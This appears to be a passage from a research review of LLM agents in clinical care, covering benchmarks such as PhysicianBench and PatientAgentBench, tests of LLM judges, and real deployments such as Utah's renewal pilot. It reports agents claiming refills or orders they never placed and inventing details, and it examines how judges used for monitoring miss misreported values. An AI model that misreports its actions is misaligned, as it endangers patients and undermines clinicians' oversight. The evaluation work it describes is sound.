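The manual review removed only 26 of 600 cases, for reasons such as a missing chest image in a pneumonia case. But an earlier automatic step had kept only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department agreed with the final one. That step excluded people whom the Boston physicians had first misdiagnosed, the patients a second opinion would help most. It also meant the treating physicians had reached the right diagnosis in every remaining case.

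The "N/A" rule may also have made the cases easier, because an unavailable scan is a hint that the real physicians saw no need for one. Nori and colleagues' simulator avoided this problem by inventing plausible results, but invented results can be wrong. A referee suggested that a clinician could stand in for the record and supply realistic results and delays, which the team left for a future study.

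MIRA and the physicians received the same hints and questioned the same orderly patient, so neither problem clearly favours MIRA. Both problems could make everyone score higher than they would in a real emergency department. GPT-4o may also have seen MIMIC-IV records during training. Ferber and colleagues consider this unlikely because researchers must register to get the data, but they can't rule it out and call their results a possible upper bound.

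### From single orders to whole consultations

MedAgentBench, published in 2025, is an earlier test of agents in a simulated FHIR record. It has 300 tasks written by clinicians, covering 100 patients. Most tasks need only one main step, such as finding a laboratory value or placing an order, so an agent could do well without being able to connect those steps.

*PhysicianBench*, released by a Stanford team in May 2026, tests agents on whole cases. The agent has to find the relevant data, interpret them, place the orders and write a note. The 100 tasks come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. They span 21 specialties and take an average of 27 tool calls.

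The team altered the records to protect patients' privacy, and 11 physicians checked the tasks. Each task has several checkpoints, with 670 across all tasks. For some checkpoints, ordinary code searches the record for the right order, with the right drug, dose and frequency. For others, code calculates a value, such as a stroke risk score, and compares it with the one in the agent's note. An LLM judge grades the reasoning and the written plan. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint in it.

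### One success or three in a row

The team ran each model three times on every task. They reported the average share of tasks a model completed in a single attempt, the share it completed at least once, and the share it completed all three times.

| Model | Single attempt | At least once in three | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
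| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 37.7% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 9.3% | 3.0% |

The all-three measure matters most for an agent that works without supervision, because the agent gets one attempt at each patient's case and nobody knows in advance whether it will succeed.

GPT-5.5's successes were concentrated in certain tasks. It completed about 28 of the 100 tasks in all three attempts, failed about 43 every time, and had mixed results on the remaining 29 or so. If it had the same 46.3% chance of success on every task, it would have completed about 10% of them all three times (0.463³) and about 85% at least once (1 − 0.537³). The actual figures were 28% and 57%.

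This uneven pattern is better than the same average success rate on every task, because a hospital could in principle limit an agent to the tasks it does reliably. But three attempts are too few to identify those tasks, because an agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will still complete it three times in a row about half the time.

GPT-5.5 did best on working up a problem and estimating risk, completing 54.9% of those tasks. It completed about 41% of tasks that involved prescribing or planning treatment. These scores date from May 2026 and don't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

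### Where the agents went wrong

The team sorted the failed checkpoints into four groups. On average across the 12 models, 50.4% were in clinical reasoning, 18.8% in carrying out actions, 18.4% in documentation and 12.4% in retrieving data. The team concludes that reasoning is the main bottleneck. However, these are shares of all failures, not failure rates. If half of the checkpoints tested reasoning, agents that were equally good at all four kinds of task would still have half of their failures in reasoning.

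GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached a wrong conclusion. They usually had the right general idea but left out something the checkpoint required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Some of these omissions would matter to a patient, while others might only mean that the agent's note was shorter than the specialist's.

GPT-5.5 made fewer errors of every kind than Claude Opus 4.6. It copied facts from the record more faithfully, while Opus wrote that one patient was not taking a stomach acid drug that was on the medicine list. GPT-5.5 also made more tool calls, 41.9 per task compared with 25.2. More tool calls aren't enough by themselves, since Kimi-K2.6 made 42.4 per task and completed only 17.0% of tasks.

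When the two agents failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the correct action in the note but never created the order. In a real hospital this error is dangerous, because a physician who reads "referred to cardiology" will assume that the referral exists, and the patient may wait for an appointment that nobody has requested. The potassium patient would face the same problem if the agent wrote a repeat blood test in the note but didn't order it.

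One failed task involved a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol. She had the secondary form, in which the glands lack the signal to produce cortisol but still make aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt and blood pressure. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, found a note that named the secondary form, and it described the note as "very informative". But it still concluded that she had the primary form, in which the glands themselves fail, mainly because her renin, another hormone, was high.

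The agent recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that replaces aldosterone. The patient didn't need it, and it could have raised her blood pressure, which was already high at times. The agent had also retrieved her aldosterone result, which was not low, although it usually is in the primary form. The agent had all the information it needed but gave one abnormal result more weight than the rest.

The team also faults the agent for mentioning an urgent cardiology referral without ordering it. But the part of the plan printed in the paper recommends a referral only if the patient's blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. Based on that part alone, waiting to place the order would be reasonable. Checkpoints can involve debatable judgments even when physicians have reviewed them.

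### How both results can be true

The two studies set different tasks and counted success differently. Weaker models don't explain the difference in their results, because MIRA ran on GPT-4o, which is older than every model in the table above.

MIRA's 87.8% measures one decision per case, the diagnosis. A *PhysicianBench* task has about seven checkpoints, and the agent must pass them all, so it can get most individual decisions right and still fail more than half of its tasks. If an agent passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 0.89^6.7, or about 46%, of the tasks. In practice, one early mistake can cause several later ones, so the true pass rate per checkpoint is probably somewhat lower than 89%.

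MIRA's results show the same pattern. It usually found the diagnosis, but it requested only 53.5% of the procedures the patients actually had. It would have scored much lower if passing a case had required both a correct diagnosis and a complete set of orders.

The cases also differed. Each of MIRA's patients had one of eight common or well-defined conditions, and the first day's tests were enough to identify it. The Stanford tasks began with a primary care physician's question for a specialist, often about a patient with a long history and several diseases.

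The last difference is that the MIRA study reports physicians' results and the Stanford study does not. The MIRA physicians requested only 38.3% of the procedures, so they would also have done poorly on an all-or-nothing score. A busy physician might well omit a monitoring plan or a safety warning too. The 46.3% therefore measures how often the agent met a demanding standard, but not whether a physician would have met it more often.

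Treatments have no effect on the simulated patients in MIRA or the Stanford records, as in ResidencyRL, so neither study can test what an agent does when a treatment fails. MIRA's simulator kept only the first value of each test, and the Stanford records change only when the agent adds something to them.

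## What kinds of mistakes do agents make, and can automatic checks find them?

An agent can harm a patient by doing something dangerous, leaving out something the patient needs, acting on wrong or outdated facts, or claiming to have done something it didn't do. In one large study of medical advice from LLMs, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Automatic checks can find many of an agent's errors, but only if they include what the record returned to the agent. In a test where errors were inserted deliberately, LLM judges given only the final answer did no better than chance.

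### Four kinds of error

PhysicianBench grouped failures by the step that went wrong, and about half were in clinical reasoning. Grouping errors by their effect on the patient makes it easier to see which ones an automatic check could detect.

Harmful actions are the most visible mistakes, because they leave an order or a recommendation that someone can inspect. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab. Her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to dampen a reaction. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist.

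When an agent omits something it should have said, there is no incorrect statement for a check to inspect. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conversations with simulated patients. Some agents recognized that a patient was suicidal but never mentioned 988, the US crisis line.

An agent can act on wrong facts. For example, it might open another patient's chart, find a low potassium level there, and order potassium for a woman whose level is already high, at 6.1. The order fits the result the agent read, but it could stop her heart. Faulty tools and misleading text in the documents an agent reads can also give it wrong facts.

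Some agents in PatientAgentBench told patients they had submitted a refill request when they had not. The false report hides the omission, much like the notes in PhysicianBench that listed orders the agents had never created.

### How harmful is the advice?

Wu and colleagues built 100 cases from electronic consultations at Stanford, the same kind of material PhysicianBench uses. They listed 4,249 actions that a physician might take in these cases, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

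The 2026 version of the study covers 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates.

For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. The worst model's rate was two-thirds of that. A short, cautious answer can look safe because it contains nothing dangerous, even when it leaves out a test the patient needed.

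The 80% share of omissions is probably somewhat too high. An LLM judge compared each answer with the physicians' list, and it often counted an action as missing when the model only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the patient's own physician. Wu and colleagues warn against treating their figures as rates of harm in real care. The models gave advice in a single reply and placed no orders, so the study can't measure errors in carrying out a plan.

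Two newer benchmarks address the same problem. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (lowering the risks of a behaviour such as drug use), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while a Claude Opus model averaged 0. But GPT-5.2 scored 0 on many of the emergency scenarios, so a model's tendency to leave things out can depend heavily on the topic. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) replaces physicians' ratings with a panel of LLMs that apply general principles of harm. This makes it cheaper to test new models, but the result depends on whether LLMs can recognize harm.

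### Agents that act for patients

PatientAgentBench, which Amazon's health AI group released in July 2026, comes closer to testing agents' actions. An LLM plays a patient who wants something done, such as a refill or an appointment. The agent has 15 tools for tasks such as booking visits, requesting prescriptions and messaging the patient's physician. Each of ten models powered the same agent in 1,200 conversations. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and an average of 3 or more was a pass.

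| Model running the agent | Completed the task | Clinical safety | Carried out steps correctly | Assessed urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 94% | 95% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 80% | 73% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 56% | 58% | 32% |

The agents had nearly identical pass rates for task completion but differed widely in safety. A benchmark that counted only finished tasks would not have shown most of that difference.

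The agent running on Qwen3-Next-80B often reported bookings and refills that had no matching tool call. It also told patients to stop drugs such as methotrexate without advising them to check with a clinician first. The weakest agents invented pharmacy details, clinicians' credentials and citations to clinical trials. The strongest agents rarely invented anything, but some running on Claude models repeatedly told patients their appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked it for July 3.

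Agents, whether weak or strong, usually recognized an obvious emergency. They did worse when a patient with several illnesses made a routine request, such as a prescription refill, because they often handled the refill without asking about symptoms.

Clinicians scored 75 of the conversations to check the judges. On safety, the judges' average was within one point of the clinicians' average 79% of the time. This is a loose standard, because one point can separate a fail (2) from a pass (3). The judges were stricter than the clinicians by almost a full point on average, so clinicians might have passed more of the agents' work. The two judges were also the two top-ranked models overall, so they may have favoured their own style even though the researchers hid the models' names.

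### Planting errors to test the judges

LLM judges also graded parts of PhysicianBench and supplied the rewards used to train ResidencyRL's agent. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) examines which errors such judges miss. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks, 137 from agents and 56 from scripts, and made 416 faulty copies, each with one deliberate error.

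Six open-weight models judged the runs: Qwen3 in two sizes, gpt-oss in two sizes, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma. Ghafouri compared them with the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. The grader uses reference answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient. The rule-based checker tests, for example, whether the agent looked up the required laboratory result before placing an order. The table gives the share of errors that each method caught when the judges were given the whole run.

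| Error inserted | Number | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used another patient's record number | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Made a dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Changed the unit but kept the number | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Placed or withheld an order against the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
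| Skipped a required laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Reported a value that contradicts the record | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Claimed an action that it never submitted | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Used the wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The judges did worst on misreported values. Majority voting made their results on these errors even worse, because it helps only when most judges are right. A review of 40 verdicts that had wrongly called a run safe found nine in which the judge's explanation said that the reported value contradicted the record.

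Medical training didn't help. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught them all.

Together, the rule-based checker and a majority of the judges caught 97% of the errors, but that figure is probably optimistic. Ghafouri kept a run as "correct" only if it had passed the checker, so the study couldn't measure how often the checker raises false alarms. The errors were also artificial, came one at a time and occurred in short tasks. The judges didn't include any of the strongest commercial models, which might do better.

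### When the final answer looks right

About three-quarters of the inserted errors left the agent's final answer unchanged. These included every wrong dose, unit and code, and every skipped laboratory check. For example, an agent might report that it has ordered potassium whether or not it first looked up the patient's potassium level.

If a judge sees only the final answer, the correct and faulty versions of such a run are identical to it. It can still seem to catch errors by flagging a large share of everything. Ghafouri therefore measured

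Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of matching correct runs flagged)

A judge that flags half of the faulty runs and half of the correct ones has a Δ of zero. The next table gives the average for the six judges when they were told to examine each step.

| What the judge could see | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
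| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing the judges the record system's responses made the largest difference to false alarms. Without them, a judge cannot tell whether a reported potassium of 3.1 matches the record. Adding the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at spotting misreported values, possibly because a fluent explanation made the wrong number seem plausible.

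The benchmark's own grader also missed errors. It passed all 38 runs with a planted error in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because it examines the orders an agent submits and not the results the agent looked up. Among 587 ordinary runs that the grader had passed, the rule-based checker found nine in which the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the result needed to justify that decision. In a different patient, skipping the lookup could leave dangerously low potassium untreated.

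### Finding what isn't there

The judges' 95% success on skipped laboratory checks may not extend to other kinds of omissions. MedAgentBench tasks tell the agent which result to check, so a judge can compare the run with the instructions, but a clinical note comes with no such list.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one that had a single error. Across eight judge designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained something false, but in only 50% to 63% when it left something out. Guessing would give 50%.

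Rewording the instructions and having judges vote didn't solve the problem. Making the judge first list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. It also wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound notes. The study covers notes but not orders, and its lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems.

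These findings support NOHARM's use of a physicians' list, which gave its judge specific actions to look for. The judge agreed with physicians on those actions about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The LLM panel in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* may miss more omissions if it has only general principles to apply.

### What this means for benchmarks and monitoring

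A benchmark score from a judge that reads only final answers is weak evidence of whether an agent acted safely. Even a judge that reads the whole run may score an agent well when it misreports laboratory values. If developers use that judge's scores as a training reward, training would do little to stop the misreporting.

When real errors are rare, most warnings about an agent are false, a problem hospitals also have with sepsis alerts. Ghafouri estimated that if 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. At 1,000 runs a day, that judge would catch eight or nine of the ten faulty runs and raise about 26 false alarms.

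Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Using all six judges raised Δ only from 0.81 to about 0.85. Wu and colleagues found that medical advice scored a modest 2.6 percentage points higher on average when a different LLM revised it than when the same LLM revised its own work, though the strength of the final reviewer mattered more.

An ordinary program is a better choice than a judge for checking anything a rule can express. It can confirm that an order exists before the agent reports it, or that the record number on the order belongs to the right patient. A judge is more useful for errors the rules don't cover. In Ghafouri's test, the checker missed every wrong code, while the average judge caught 95% of them.

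### Does an agent's confidence predict its errors?

If an agent could detect when it was likely to be wrong, it could hand those cases to a clinician. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) tested several signals of confidence on 551 cases adapted from the MIRA study. The agent used GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

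One signal was the probability that the model assigned to its own words. For a diagnosis of *k* tokens, it is

*S* = [P(*t*₁) × P(*t*₂) × … × P(*t*ₖ)]^(1/*k*)

where each P is the probability of a token given the text before it. Another signal was how little the agent hedged, with words such as "possibly". The researchers also ran each case five times and measured how similar the five diagnoses were.

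Agreement between runs gave a correct diagnosis a higher score than a wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 79% for a lack of hedging in the agent's explanation and 75% for the model's probability. Explanations full of medical terms were no more likely to be right.

An agent's wording therefore gives some warning of errors, but running the agent on the same case more than once gives more. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the agent to state its confidence as a percentage, and such numbers can be hard to interpret. When Ghafouri asked the judges for the probability that a run was unsafe, many gave a high probability for runs they had just called safe.

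Confidence was least helpful when the information was bad. In a separate test, the researchers removed the simulated patient's history, so the LLM playing the patient made up symptoms. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and its answers agreed much less from run to run. But in the pneumonia cases, the model's probability and the certainty of its wording both rose as accuracy dropped.

The researchers also simulated a rule that lets the agent handle a case alone only if its five diagnoses agree closely.

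| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent handles the case alone | 269 | 3 |
| Clinician reviews the case | 230 | 49 |

The rule sent 49 of the 52 errors to a clinician, but clinicians also had to review 230 correct diagnoses. The agent made three errors in the 272 cases it kept, a rate of 1.1%, but with so few errors the true rate could be about 3%. On VivaBench, a harder set of published cases, the best result with another model was 89.9% accuracy on the 32% of cases the agent kept. A hospital would need to set the threshold again for its own model and patients.

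Repeated runs can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. In one case, the agent kept diagnosing multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. Some other consistent "errors" were problems with the reference answers. For example, one diagnosis had no billing code of its own.

The five runs also used about five times as much computing as one run, and each included a new conversation with the simulated patient. A real patient is unlikely to answer the same questions five times. A hospital could record one conversation, repeat only the agent's later steps, and hold any orders until the runs agree. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether agreement would predict errors as well that way.

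## What has happened when such systems were used with real patients?

The clearest benefit to real patients comes from insulin pumps that adjust the dose automatically, which don't use an LLM. In Kenya, clinicians who received advice from an LLM made fewer errors, but their patients were not clearly better off. Utah has agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one, but physicians were still approving every renewal in October 2026.

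The table lists the systems by how much each may eventually do alone, using Liu and Liu's levels.

| System | Level | What the published results measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Kenya | A1 | Errors in visit records, and whether patients felt better |
| AMIE, Boston | A1 | Safety, match with the final diagnosis, and ratings of its plans |
| Closed-loop insulin pumps | A3 | Patients' blood glucose |
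| UpDoc | A3 | Patients' blood glucose, in a small trial of an earlier system |
| Doctronic, Utah | A2 so far, A3 planned | Agreement with physicians |

### Advice to clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of AI Consult, a tool in the clinics' record system that runs on GPT-4o. When a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the tool checks it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians still make every decision and can ignore a yellow signal, but they must open and acknowledge a red one before continuing.

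Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the other half, it ran in the background with its signals hidden. The main study period lasted seven weeks in March and April 2025, after a month for clinicians to get used to the tool. The two groups had 39,579 visits in total, though the paper's abstract gives 39,849. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

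| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, about 18 for diagnosis and 14 for treatment. Even with the tool, the reviewers found a treatment error in about half of the visits.

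The reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Random disagreement usually makes a real effect look smaller, so it's unlikely to explain the improvement. A bigger concern is that the reviewers saw only the records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect better notes rather than better care.

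Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, and only about 39% answered. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference this small would have taken about 24,000 answers in each group, and the study had fewer than 8,000.

How patients feel may also be a poor measure of whether they received the right treatment. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they think they need. For example, a patient who wants an antibiotic for a cold may be happier if they get one.

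Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One patient died in each group. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after hidden red signals had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had recommended giving oxygen. The infant's case came early in the study, when red signals didn't always appear properly, and the clinician may never have seen them.

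Clinicians needed encouragement to act on the advice. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red signal unresolved. In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only about 4%, which was not statistically significant. Penda then coached its clinicians, told them how they compared with their colleagues and appointed a champion at each clinic. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other.

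The extra checking also made visits longer, typically 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so this could take more than 50 extra hours of clinicians' time each day. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### AMIE with real patients

Google's AMIE had already done well with actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 adults who had booked urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient described the problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The patient's clinician received the conversation and a summary.

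A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in danger or became very distressed. No chat met the criteria for stopping, but the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 3%. (When an event doesn't occur in any of *n* cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*.) The supervising physician also spoke with each patient afterwards and corrected any mistakes, so the study can't show what would happen if patients used AMIE unsupervised.

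Eight weeks later, researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three suggestions in 75%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the clinicians had access to AMIE's suggestions before the visit and may have been influenced by them when making their diagnoses.

AMIE also wrote treatment plans, which the researchers kept from both patients and clinicians. Raters who didn't know who had written each plan found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. When actors played the patients, specialists had generally preferred AMIE's plans. Part of the change may be because clinicians in a real clinic know which tests are available and what the patient can manage.

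The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it couldn't show whether AMIE improved anyone's health. It also excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints, didn't speak English as their main language, or had only a phone to chat on. Some of these patients might have the most trouble using an AI interview.

### Insulin pumps that set their own dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to replace it every day. Too little insulin raises their blood glucose, and too much can cause a seizure or death. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. A program predicts how the level will change, and a pump increases, reduces or stops the insulin. In most of these systems, the user still has to enter meals. Nobody approves the individual adjustments, so the system works at A3.

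The FDA approved the first closed-loop insulin pump in 2016, so these pumps have a much longer record than any LLM agent. In a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to a closed-loop system or to a pump and sensor without automatic control. Over six months, the closed-loop group's time with glucose in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The closed-loop group also spent slightly less time with low glucose.

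This trial measured a change in the patients' bodies, so nobody had to judge whether the program's choices resembled a physician's. It was too short to measure complications such as kidney disease.

Like the autonomous eye-screening system, an insulin pump has one narrow job. It mainly controls one variable, glucose, which a sensor measures every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If the pump gives too much insulin, the next readings show glucose falling, and the program can stop the flow. Insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, so the dose still needs limits.

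An agent that manages the potassium patient's spironolactone would get much less feedback than an insulin pump does. Her potassium may rise over days or weeks without causing symptoms, and the agent could detect the rise only from her next blood test. The success of insulin pumps is good evidence that software can safely adjust a drug when it can measure the effect almost at once, but weaker evidence for drugs whose effects go unmeasured for months.

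### UpDoc and insulin for type 2 diabetes

UpDoc (2026) announced on June 25 that the FDA had cleared its system, which the company calls the first cleared medical software to use LLMs that talk directly with patients. Gupta, writing in the Hindustan Times, dates the clearance to 2025, so UpDoc may have announced it some time after receiving it.

In the company's example, a patient with type 2 diabetes has rising glucose. The system detects the trend, starts adjusting the insulin dose within physician-approved limits, arranges a follow-up test and records everything in the EHR, all without an appointment. The system works more slowly than a closed-loop pump, but the task has some of the same advantages, since patients can measure their glucose at home and the physician limits the dose.

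The announcement gives no patient results. It lists Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health as early users, but a physician at Allegheny refers to the system's "future integration" with Allegheny's records.

UpDoc also cites a trial that its founders led at Stanford. This appears to be *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023). Sharif Vakili is now UpDoc's chief executive. The trial randomly assigned 32 adults to standard care or to a voice assistant that asked about their glucose and gave insulin dose instructions under a protocol chosen by their clinician. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 people with the assistant had reached their glucose goal, compared with 4 of the 16 in standard care.

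That difference is large, and it was measured in glucose itself rather than in agreement with a clinician. But 16 people are too few to reveal an uncommon danger such as severe low glucose. The trial also finished recruiting in 2022, before patient-facing LLMs were common, so it is weak evidence of how safely an LLM would handle the same conversations. An LLM can respond to a much wider range of answers than a fixed script can, so it can also make mistakes in more ways.

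### How Utah's renewal pilot works

The Utah pilot would eventually go further than UpDoc, because no clinician would set limits for the individual patient. Doctronic, the company behind the system, signed an agreement with the state in October 2025. According to Deseret News (2026), the program went live in December, and the state announced it in January 2026. Utah waived its own rules on who may prescribe. That waiver doesn't settle whether federal law permits the pilot, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene.

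The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the system renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, changes in health and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit the system's guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The original list of drugs it can renew has 192 entries. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

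| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Phase 1 is A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, and the other two phases are A3. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a different phase 2 from the one in the signed agreement, with physicians checking only 10% of cases. If that is the current plan, physicians would miss far more errors than under the agreement. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase.

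### The case for the pilot

Utah and Doctronic argue that many people stop taking their medicine because renewing it is difficult. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and research linking missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost.

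The office also argues that ordinary renewals are less careful than critics suggest. A physician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review. Utah lets pharmacists give emergency refills without asking the prescriber, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose full records they've never seen. On this view, it is fair to compare the system with the care people get now, which for some is no renewal at all.

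This is a reasonable argument for running a pilot, but it depends on the system getting medicine to people who would otherwise go without it. The published results don't measure whether it does. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after launch, the office wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet and planned to collect most of that evidence in later phases.

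### The clinical objections

Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh criticized the pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, they argue that people also miss medicine because of its cost, its side effects or a complicated schedule, and that automatic renewal can't fix those problems. Gerke accepts that automatic renewal may help some patients, but she points out that people's health changes all the time, and she thinks including drugs that need individual doses would be dangerous.

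The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made a similar objection in April and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a new problem, and that without that check patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

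The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the program already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection only for phase 1, because the later phases are meant to remove this review.

The missing records would matter for the potassium patient. Both of her drugs, lisinopril and spironolactone, are on the original list. Surescripts could confirm she was collecting them, but its dispensing records don't contain her potassium or kidney results. High potassium often causes no symptoms, so she might truthfully answer that she feels well. The system asks about laboratory tests, but its decision would then depend on whether she knew a test was due or what the last one had shown.

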